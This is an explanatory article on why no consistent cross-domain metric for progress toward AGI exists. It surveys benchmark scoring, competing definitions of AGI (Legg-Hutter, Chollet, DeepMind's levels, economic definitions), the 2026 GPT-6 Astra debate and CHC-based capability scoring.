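# Measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence: why no consistent cross-domain performance metric exists

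## What a general performance metric would have to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad abilities at roughly human level or better, though researchers dispute the exact definition. Many people would like a single number that shows how far today's systems are from AGI. It would have to rise as a system becomes more capable, at chemistry as well as at programming, and put any two systems in order. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told reporters that he believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). No agreed measurement could settle whether he was right. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, starts from the observation that the field has no clear framework for measuring progress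 toward AGI.

### From answers to a score

Most of the data for a general metric comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Each question or task in it is called an item. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer.

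Multiple-choice items are the simplest to score. MMLU, a benchmark from 2020 whose name stands for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, covers subjects from history to genetics. An item in its style might ask which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere and offer (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) carbon dioxide and (D) argon. The model replies "B". A short program picks the letter out of the reply, compares it with the stored answer and records a 1. For a wrong letter it records a 0. The score S is the average of these marks: if x_i is the mark on item i and the benchmark has n items, then

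S = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n) / n

and a model with 80 right answers out of 100 scores 80%.

Coding benchmarks need more complicated scoring, because many different programs can solve the same problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source projects in the programming language Python. In one of them, `authenticate()`, the login function in the website-building toolkit Django, queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The programmers who fixed the fault added two lines that make the function stop early when the username or password is missing. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and has to produce a change to the code. The scoring software applies the change and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. One group fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other already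 passes and must keep passing, which catches repairs that break something else. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) states that an item counts as solved only if every test passes. A model that finds the right place but gets one detail wrong therefore scores 0, the same as a model that writes nonsense.

### Score, capability and usefulness

A score records how a particular model performed on particular items, and people infer the model's capabilities from that record. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from philosophy under which a system has the capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". By this definition, a model that fails an item may still have the capability, since it may have known the answer but put it in the wrong format. A correct answer can also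 mislead if the question appeared in the model's training data. Kearns (2026) remarks in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users and policymakers care little about any particular mathematics benchmark. They care whether the system can do mathematics, because that bears on whether it can file taxes or teach children.

Psychologists faced this problem long ago with traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles introducing them offered evidence of construct validity.

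A general metric would also have to measure usefulness at work, which test scores can overstate. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had four programmers who maintain projects in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written code changes. The reviewers also saw human-written changes and didn't know which were which. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests, some for poor style, some for breaking other code, and some for failing to fix the fault. The reviewers were inconsistent, accepting only 68% of the human-written repairs that the projects had adopted. After adjustment for this, their acceptance rate for AI-written changes was on average about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

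METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise after review, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. The same score could therefore be a fair guide to what those models could do but a poor one to how much work they would save a maintainer.

### Five requirements

A metric that covers every domain has to support inferences of this kind far beyond any one test. To be consistent, it needs a defined target, a representative sample of tasks, and a common unit. Its scores must also be comparable between models and over time, and must predict performance on new tasks.

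A general performance metric first needs a defined target, because everything else depends on it. If nobody has defined what the metric measures, one reader can take a score as proof of AGI and another can take the same score as proof of its absence, and further testing won't settle the disagreement. Definitions are often missing or contested even for much narrower targets. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the articles defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested.

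The items in a benchmark are a sample of a much larger body of possible items. If they are chosen because they are easy to collect, the score reflects performance on those items rather than on the larger body. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks drew their items only from readily accessible datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part. They give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. It forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

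Statistics can estimate the error from sampling test items, but not the error from leaving out tasks that nobody thought to include. If the items are a random draw from the tasks of interest, a score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A general metric would also have to sample whole domains, and there is no agreed list of domains to draw from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no taxonomy of capabilities is widely accepted.

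A general metric would need a common unit because equal scores on different tests can represent different levels of performance. Suppose a model gets 80% on a four-option knowledge test and 80% on a coding test. Blind guessing earns 25% on the knowledge test. If the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then 0.80 = k + 0.25(1 − k), which gives k ≈ 0.73. The highest achievable score can also be below 100%. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating.

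Guessing earns almost nothing on the coding test, because a random edit will hardly ever repair a program, but the test's scores can be wrong for other reasons. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct solutions, and others have tests that accept incomplete ones. The best score on that benchmark had reached 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten percentage points of that score came from broken ones.

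Correcting every faulty item would still not make the two scores comparable. A model that completes every small repair but no large ones would score 80% on a coding test with 80 small repairs and 20 large ones. If 40 of the small repairs were replaced with large ones, the same model would score 40%, with no change in its ability. The score on the knowledge test likewise depends on the mix of familiar and obscure questions, and the mix in one test has no fixed relation to the mix in the other.

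Such scores can usually rank systems but not measure how far apart they are. Lewis (2026) illustrates this in *General capability* with a school mathematics test. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better. Measuring amounts requires steps of equal size, just as one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer. Without a common unit, an average across domains adds quantities of different kinds, and "twice as much progress" has no definite meaning.

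Comparability depends partly on keeping test conditions the same, because a difference in conditions between two models or two dates looks like a difference in ability. In February 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI overhauled the software around the models in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified and raised the limits on how much text they could process. Performance improved significantly, and the default graph on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now leaves out all results from before the change.

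Tests also become less useful over time. From 2024 on, leading models all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, and Lee writes that differences within so narrow a range could be random noise. A metric meant to last for years must therefore replace old tests and link the new ones to them. Part of a rise in scores may also come from models remembering answers they have already seen. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some SWE-bench Verified items.

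Prediction is the hardest requirement, and without it a metric only summarises past tests. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces the reasoning that usually leads from a score to a decision. A model does well on a broad set of tests, and someone credits it with general reasoning. A company builds a product on the model and expects it to do a professional task. Human reviewers are supposed to catch the remaining errors, and the expected savings justify the purchase. Even when there is good evidence for each of two consecutive steps, the combined inference may not be well supported, because the system or the conditions may change between them. For example, vendors of legal-research software advertised their tools as free of hallucinations, meaning invented content, based on how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

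Adding more test items may not help. A model that does well on legal questions may have a general skill in legal reasoning, or only a skill in answering questions about a text that the examiner supplies. Both descriptions fit every item in the test, but they imply different results when a client needs a search of current law. Reynolds compares this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction, in which every observation so far fits two hypotheses that imply different things about the next case. More questions of the same type would also fit both descriptions, so distinguishing between them requires a different type of task.

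Some researchers replace the single total with a capability profile, which lists a separate score for each kind of ability. Burnell and colleagues propose one for ten cognitive faculties, including memory and reasoning. A profile avoids combining these scores, but it still needs sound tests for each faculty, and it gives no overall ranking when one system remembers better and another reasons better. Burnell and colleagues do not offer their profile as a substitute for trials in the setting where a system will work.

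### Who would use the number

Researchers mainly want to see trends. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tracks them by combining results from many benchmarks into a single scale. In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Greg Burnham calls the ECI's growth trends very useful for detecting whether progress has accelerated, but leaves open what underlying quantity the index measures. For tracking trends, having scores that are comparable over time matters more than defining exactly what they measure.

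A company deciding whether to release a model needs something more specific than a general total, because a model with a middling total could still be dangerous in one respect. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training build and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after determining that the model's hacking abilities could reach the level the company labels "critical".

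Governments that want to set thresholds need a measure that applies equally to every developer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have a patchwork of benchmarks that often fail to predict real-world performance. Developers have begun to propose shared measures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, to compare developers and inform common safety standards. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit.

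Single indices of AI capability exist and are useful. The claim to test is that none of them meets all five requirements at once. If it is true, an index that works for plotting a trend may not be suitable for approving a release or writing a law.

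## Competing definitions of general intelligence and the tests they imply

Definitions of AGI differ in what they count as an achievement. One uses the reward a system earns in simulated worlds. Others use how efficiently it learns, how it ranks among skilled adults, or how much paid work it does better than people. A framework from a team led by Dan Hendrycks compares systems with humans in ten cognitive domains (Fortune, 2026). Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the leading proposals measure different quantities, rather than giving competing estimates of the same one.

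### Reward in every computable environment

The most ambitious proposal is a mathematical formula. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) surveyed psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and a correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

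An agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards in all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
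- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of an environment, and it halves with every extra bit in the environment's program. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with an 11-bit program has 1/2,048. Some such weighting is unavoidable because E contains infinitely many environments, which cannot all have equal weights. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that it is best to assume the simplest explanation of the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Under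 these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns will earn more reward on average.

A practical test would run an agent through a large sample of simulated environments and combine its rewards according to the weights. The test would need a substitute for K, which no program can compute exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a usable version of the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and they concede that the original measure cannot evaluate real agents directly.

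### Why the ranking depends on the weights

If every possible problem counted equally, no agent would outperform another on average. Mathematicians call this the no-free-lunch theorem. For example, suppose two programs have seen the binary digits 0, 0, 0 and must guess the next one. The first always guesses that the pattern will continue, and the second always guesses that it will break. Half of all possible continuations start with 0 and half start with 1, so each program is right half the time. The first does better only if unbroken patterns are more common, or count for more, than broken ones.

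The theorem does not prevent one system from being better than another in practice, because the problems that people actually face are far from an even sample of all possible problems. But any measure that separates two systems has to favour some problems over others, and a different preference can reverse the result. Suppose that agents A and B face only two environments:

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/2 |
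|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

A wins under the first pair of weights and B under the second, although neither has changed its behaviour.

The weights in Legg and Hutter's formula depend on the choice of computer, because they follow from program length, and a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. If environment 1 needs one bit and environment 2 needs two bits on one machine, their weights are 1/2 and 1/4, but a machine with a different design could reverse them. Legg and Hutter considered this a minor problem. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, equal to the length of a translator from one machine to the other, and they expected that number to be small for reasonable machines. But even ten extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

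Hutter himself later helped show how serious this is. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an environment in which the agent's first action decides everything. One action leads to the maximum reward forever ("heaven"), and another leads to no reward forever ("hell"). They choose weights that give this environment 99.9% of the total. An agent therefore scores above 0.999 if its first action is the right one and below 0.001 if it is the wrong one, regardless of how it would perform in any other environment.

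Leike and Hutter also prove that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Conversely, the theoretical agent AIXI, which gets the highest possible score under one set of weights, can score almost zero under another. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Ruling out such strange machines would require a definition of a natural machine, which is hard to give. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but they report that one mathematical attempt to single out natural machines failed. Another idea is to accept only machines that are easy to translate to and from a standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

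### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system learns new skills within a stated range of tasks. He accepts that a measure of intelligence needs such a range, but he objects to testing skill alone because developers can achieve high skill with unlimited training data or by building the solution into the system. A chess program, for example, can beat every human and still be unable to learn draughts.

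Chollet's measure therefore accounts for three things besides the scope: what the system knew from the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the test differs from that practice (the generalisation difficulty). *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) simplifies the definition to the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required. Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar board game and both come to win 80% of their matches, one after 50 practice games and the other after 50,000. A test of skill would rate them equal, but Chollet's measure would rate the first well ahead, unless its programmers had supplied it with the strategy.

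Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale and compares human intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, but no human body can function on the surface of Venus. The human mind has similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points but much worse at finding the longest. Chollet concludes that tests of general intelligence should use tasks that humans can do and measure performance against theirs. He writes that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective", and doesn't claim that his own choice is neutral. Leike and Hutter use the same words to describe Legg and Hutter's formula.

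To make the comparison fair, he would use only tasks that rely on knowledge humans are thought to be born with, such as that objects persist when out of sight, that some things pursue goals, and that small numbers can be added. He would exclude language and school knowledge. The current test in this line, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system in an unfamiliar environment. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the system has to explore, work out how things behave, identify a goal and plan how to reach it.

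Experience is the hardest part of the measure to apply to language models. An examiner can count the moves a model makes during a test, but it is much harder to tell how much of its training prepared it for that kind of puzzle. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. For some purposes, skill matters more than efficient learning. A patient, for example, would rather have a superb surgeon who learned slowly than a fairly good one who learned quickly.

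### Depth and breadth on separate axes

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) return to measuring skill in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They classify systems by what they can do rather than how they do it, so a system need not learn or think as humans do. Their scheme has two axes. Depth is how well a system performs a task compared with people, and breadth is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given depth. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, has great depth but almost no breadth.

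The scale of depth has five levels above "no AI". An "Emerging" system is at least equal to an unskilled human. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. From "Competent" upwards, the comparison is only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of people fluent in English. A system counts as general if it reaches the threshold on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI", because these systems were competent at short essays and simple programs but not at most other tasks. No public system had reached "Competent AGI", which they considered the closest match to what earlier writers had meant by AGI.

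The scheme replaces a single threshold with a series of levels, and it prevents a system that excels at only one task from counting as general. But its ratings depend heavily on what "most" means. A system might reach the 95th percentile of skilled adults on six tasks out of ten and only the 20th on the other four. It would be an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging, two levels lower, if "most" means at least eight out of ten. Replacing two of its weak tasks with two strong ones would restore the higher rating. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that an unambiguous classification would need a standard set of tasks, which their paper doesn't supply.

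The breadth axis is also much coarser than the depth axis, with only two values, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this split and proposed five levels of generality instead. At the fourth level in their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), an agent can operate successfully in most human cognitive domains. Finer levels better describe systems between the extremes, but someone still has to decide where one domain ends and another begins.

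### Economically valuable work and the Microsoft clause

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A test based on this definition would list the kinds of work that people pay for, weight them by their value, and measure how much of the total a system does better than people. Researchers can take the weights from the market instead of inventing them, and Morris and colleagues count this as a strength of the definition. Their main objection is that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, may have no clear price. They add that a system may be able to do valuable work but never be used for it, for legal or social reasons. If economically valuable work includes manual labour, a language model without a robot body could hardly qualify. They doubt that OpenAI meant to include manual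 labour, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

Another drawback of market weights is that they change when AI changes the market. Suppose an economy consists of translation worth $60 million a year and nursing worth $40 million. A system that outperforms people only at translation covers most of the value (60%), so it meets the definition. If competition from the system then halves the price of translation and the volume stays the same, translation is worth $30 million out of $70 million, or 43%, and the system no longer meets the definition even though it has lost no ability.

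For several years, a great deal of money depended on the term AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, traces the history of the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, with $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI insisted that Microsoft would lose its rights to any later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. According to Huxiu, the contract never clearly defined AGI. In 2023 the companies added a second trigger, based on a system's ability to generate profits of around $100 billion.

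Profit is much easier to check than general intelligence, but it measures commercial success. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, or build a very general system and sell little of it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Microsoft that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In February 2026 the two companies stated jointly that the AGI provisions remained in force.

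Two months later, in April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement to replace the AGI triggers with dates. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and revenue sharing until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI. When Brockman announced "the AGI era" that September, a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. According to Huxiu, he answered that the term no longer had any connection with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a mission-level, spiritual concept.

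### Generality without intelligence

The trouble may come from trying to measure intelligence at all. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping the concept and measuring generality directly. As part of their case, they compared models' results on the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks with the same models' results on LMArena, where people choose between models' answers. They found that people did not necessarily prefer the model with the higher ARC-AGI score.

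The rest of the argument is conceptual and covers three assumptions behind tests of intelligence, each expressed as a formula. In all three formulas, f(t) is model M's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution that describes how often each task comes up.

- Generality is the model's expected performance across the whole range of tasks: E_G(M) = the average of f(t) when tasks come from Q.
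- Stability is the assumption that a fixed set of tasks S can represent the rest: E_S(M) = F(f(t) for every t in S), where F is a rule for combining the scores.
- Realism is the assumption that performance comes from an underlying trait, I(M), which each task converts into a score through a function g_t: E_R(M) = the average of g_t(I(M)) when tasks come from Q.

Dhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports, and it adapts to each. The second assumes that handball and badminton are the sports that matter and builds a robot that fails at polo. The third tries to build a general athletic intelligence, but no single version suits the conflicting demands of the three games. Dhar and colleagues conclude that one can pursue generality without a fixed set of tasks or a hidden trait.

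A tester does not need to believe in a hidden trait. If such a trait exists, g_t(I(M)) is another way of writing f(t), so the formulas for realism and generality give the same score, though the trait may help explain it. The argument against a fixed set of tasks is also persuasive, since uses of AI change and old benchmarks become less useful.

Measuring generality instead of intelligence still requires choosing Q. One robot might score 0.9 at handball, 0.9 at badminton and 0.3 at polo, while another scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. If the three sports come up equally often, the first robot averages 0.70 and the second 0.67. If half of all matches are polo and the rest are split equally between the other two sports, the first averages 0.60 and the second 0.70, so the ranking reverses, as it did for the two agents above.

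Dhar and colleagues themselves consider an average insufficient, because two models can have the same average even though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They arrange tasks by difficulty h and plot the model's success rate at each difficulty as a curve, ψ(h). They then define a second measure of generality, Γ = 1/S_M, where S_M is the spread of the curve. A model whose successes cluster on the easier tasks and then stop has a small spread and a high Γ, while one with scattered successes has a low Γ.

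In their view, plotting success rate against difficulty makes the result stable when the distribution of tasks changes, but this holds only for some changes. If hard tasks become more common while the mix of subjects at each difficulty stays the same, the curve doesn't change. But each point is an average over the tasks at that difficulty, so it depends on the mix of subjects. A model might solve all the chemistry tasks and none of the legal ones at some difficulty. Its success rate there is 50% if the two are equally common, and 90% if nine out of ten tasks are chemistry. Putting both subjects on one difficulty scale also requires someone to decide which chemistry tasks are as hard as which legal ones.

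Γ also cannot measure progress by itself. If one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond, and another solves every task up to difficulty 2, the formula gives the first a Γ of about 3.5 and the second about 1.2. The second scores lower even though it can do everything the first can and more.

Dhar and colleagues also prove that testing on n independent tasks instead of one reduces the error of the estimate by a factor of about √n. Their proof assumes that the tasks are drawn at random from Q, so it cannot show that Q was the right distribution. Their proposal is still useful because a tester can state a distribution openly, sample from it and replace it when uses change, without first settling what intelligence is.

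### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The arguments that followed OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 show how these definitions work in practice. Brockman said in an interview that people might look back on this as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on X that "AGI has arrived". Huang has an obvious commercial interest. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that at the same time he promised 400,000 more of the chips that run such models. OpenAI's leaders did not all agree with Brockman. Huxiu notes that about a week before the launch, chief executive Sam Altman had said the company was not quite there, while chief research officer Mark Chen put it 80% of the way.

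On 10 September 2026 the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on the subject, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, a paper that compares Astra with the tests researchers have proposed. It notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra's results were impressive but uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3 it scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

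There was little to compare for many of the older proposals, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, attending university as a robot student, and holding down ordinary jobs. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, the AGI Society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Around the same time, OpenAI had announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had generated the proposed proof, which the company had then used Astra to formalise and verify. Independent experts had not yet settled whether the proof was correct.

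Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, chose ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus had earlier proposed five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues had commented that failing some of these five might show that a system is not AGI, but that passing them all might not show that it is. Such lists usefully fix the threshold in advance, though the choice of tasks determines how hard it is to reach. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research firm Forrester, objects that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond the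 human level.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that AGI arrived years before Astra. He and Peter Norvig made this argument in a 2023 essay, on the grounds that language models could already do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. He tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Predicting the next word of any text requires broad knowledge of the world, and a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is essential but reply that it must come with adequate performance, so they do not yet consider a model general enough if it writes code and does mathematics unreliably.

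Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, considers efficient learning the missing element. He argues that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a human being and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better than people. ARC Prize's tests measure efficiency within a new game, after training is over, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels. Bach also counts the training itself, for which a model has to consume much of the internet. Astra may therefore be more efficient than people within a game but much less efficient once training is included. ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score on its benchmark would not prove AGI.

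Part of the dispute is about facts. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus calls the model impressive and says that the key question is how robust its abilities are. He expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks, which trials could confirm or refute. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The extra speed could count heavily in the model's favour under OpenAI's economic definition, but it counts for little under a definition that requires originality.

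Before Astra existed, Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based on task performance but failed under DeepMind's levels, a comparison with human cognitive abilities, and Chollet's definition. It could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exercise illustrates the disagreement more than it measures it. The people who judged Astra are divided in the same way. A higher benchmark score would make no difference to Agüera y Arcas, who believes the matter has been settled since the first large language models, and it would not persuade Bach unless the model had also learned from far less data.

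## Measuring models against human cognitive abilities

Morris and colleagues had no standard set of tasks for classifying systems. Psychology is a possible source, since psychologists have tested human abilities for more than a century. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, adapted human tests into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Burnell and colleagues proposed comparing a system with a sample of people in ten areas and keeping the results separate. Both frameworks assume that categories of human ability are also useful for describing what machines can do.

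### How psychologists mapped human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues based their framework on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines the work of three psychologists. Raymond Cattell distinguished the ability to solve unfamiliar problems from knowledge gained through learning. John Horn added further broad abilities, and in a 1993 survey of earlier studies, John Carroll arranged abilities in levels. The top level is general intelligence, the middle level contains broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing, and the bottom level contains narrow ones such as induction (working out a rule from examples) and spatial scanning (for instance, finding a path through a maze). By the 2000s, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals had moved towards this design.

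The evidence for the theory comes mostly from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that account for the correlations between many test scores. Suppose 1,000 people take tests of vocabulary, history, mental rotation and paper folding. Vocabulary and history scores correlate at 0.72, and rotation and folding scores at 0.64. The mixed pairs, such as vocabulary and rotation, correlate at only 0.32 to 0.36. People who do well on one test tend to do well on all four, but the tests form two clusters.

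A simple model of a person's score on test i is

X_i = α_i + λ_i × ξ + ε_i

- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the person's level on the factor behind the test, which nobody can observe directly.
- λ_i is the loading, which shows how strongly the score depends on that factor.
- α_i is the expected score of someone whose level on the factor is zero.
- ε_i is everything else that affects the score, including luck.

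On a standardised scale, the correlation between two tests of the same factor is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary and 0.8 for history give 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and loadings of 0.8 for both rotation and folding give 0.64. If the two factors correlate at 0.5, the correlation between vocabulary and rotation should be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, as in the data. A psychologist might name the factors "verbal knowledge" and "visual processing" and attribute the correlation between them to a general factor one level up.

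The method works only because people differ. If everyone got full marks in history, the history scores would not correlate with any other scores, and the analysis could not detect the ability behind them. CHC theory therefore describes how people vary, which may not be the same as listing the parts a mind needs.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues propose defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. The definition excludes physical skills such as movement and touch, and it is not meant to predict economic value. They derived ten domains from the broad abilities in CHC theory and weighted each at 10% of the total score. They then divided each domain into narrower abilities worth a few percentage points each.

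For some of these abilities, a human test can be used almost unchanged. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by a rule that the examiner does not reveal, such as colour or shape, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule occasionally changes without warning. A model that makes fewer than 15 errors earns one point for adaptation.

Other points depend on school exams or existing AI benchmarks. A model earns both points for science by getting the top mark in at least two of the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American pupils take for university-level courses. It earns both points for arithmetic by answering more than 95% of GSM8K questions correctly. Evaluators must also check that the model has not memorised the answers and that its performance holds up when they reword the questions.

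The ten domain scores behind the two published totals, in percentage points, are:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
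| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in active attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
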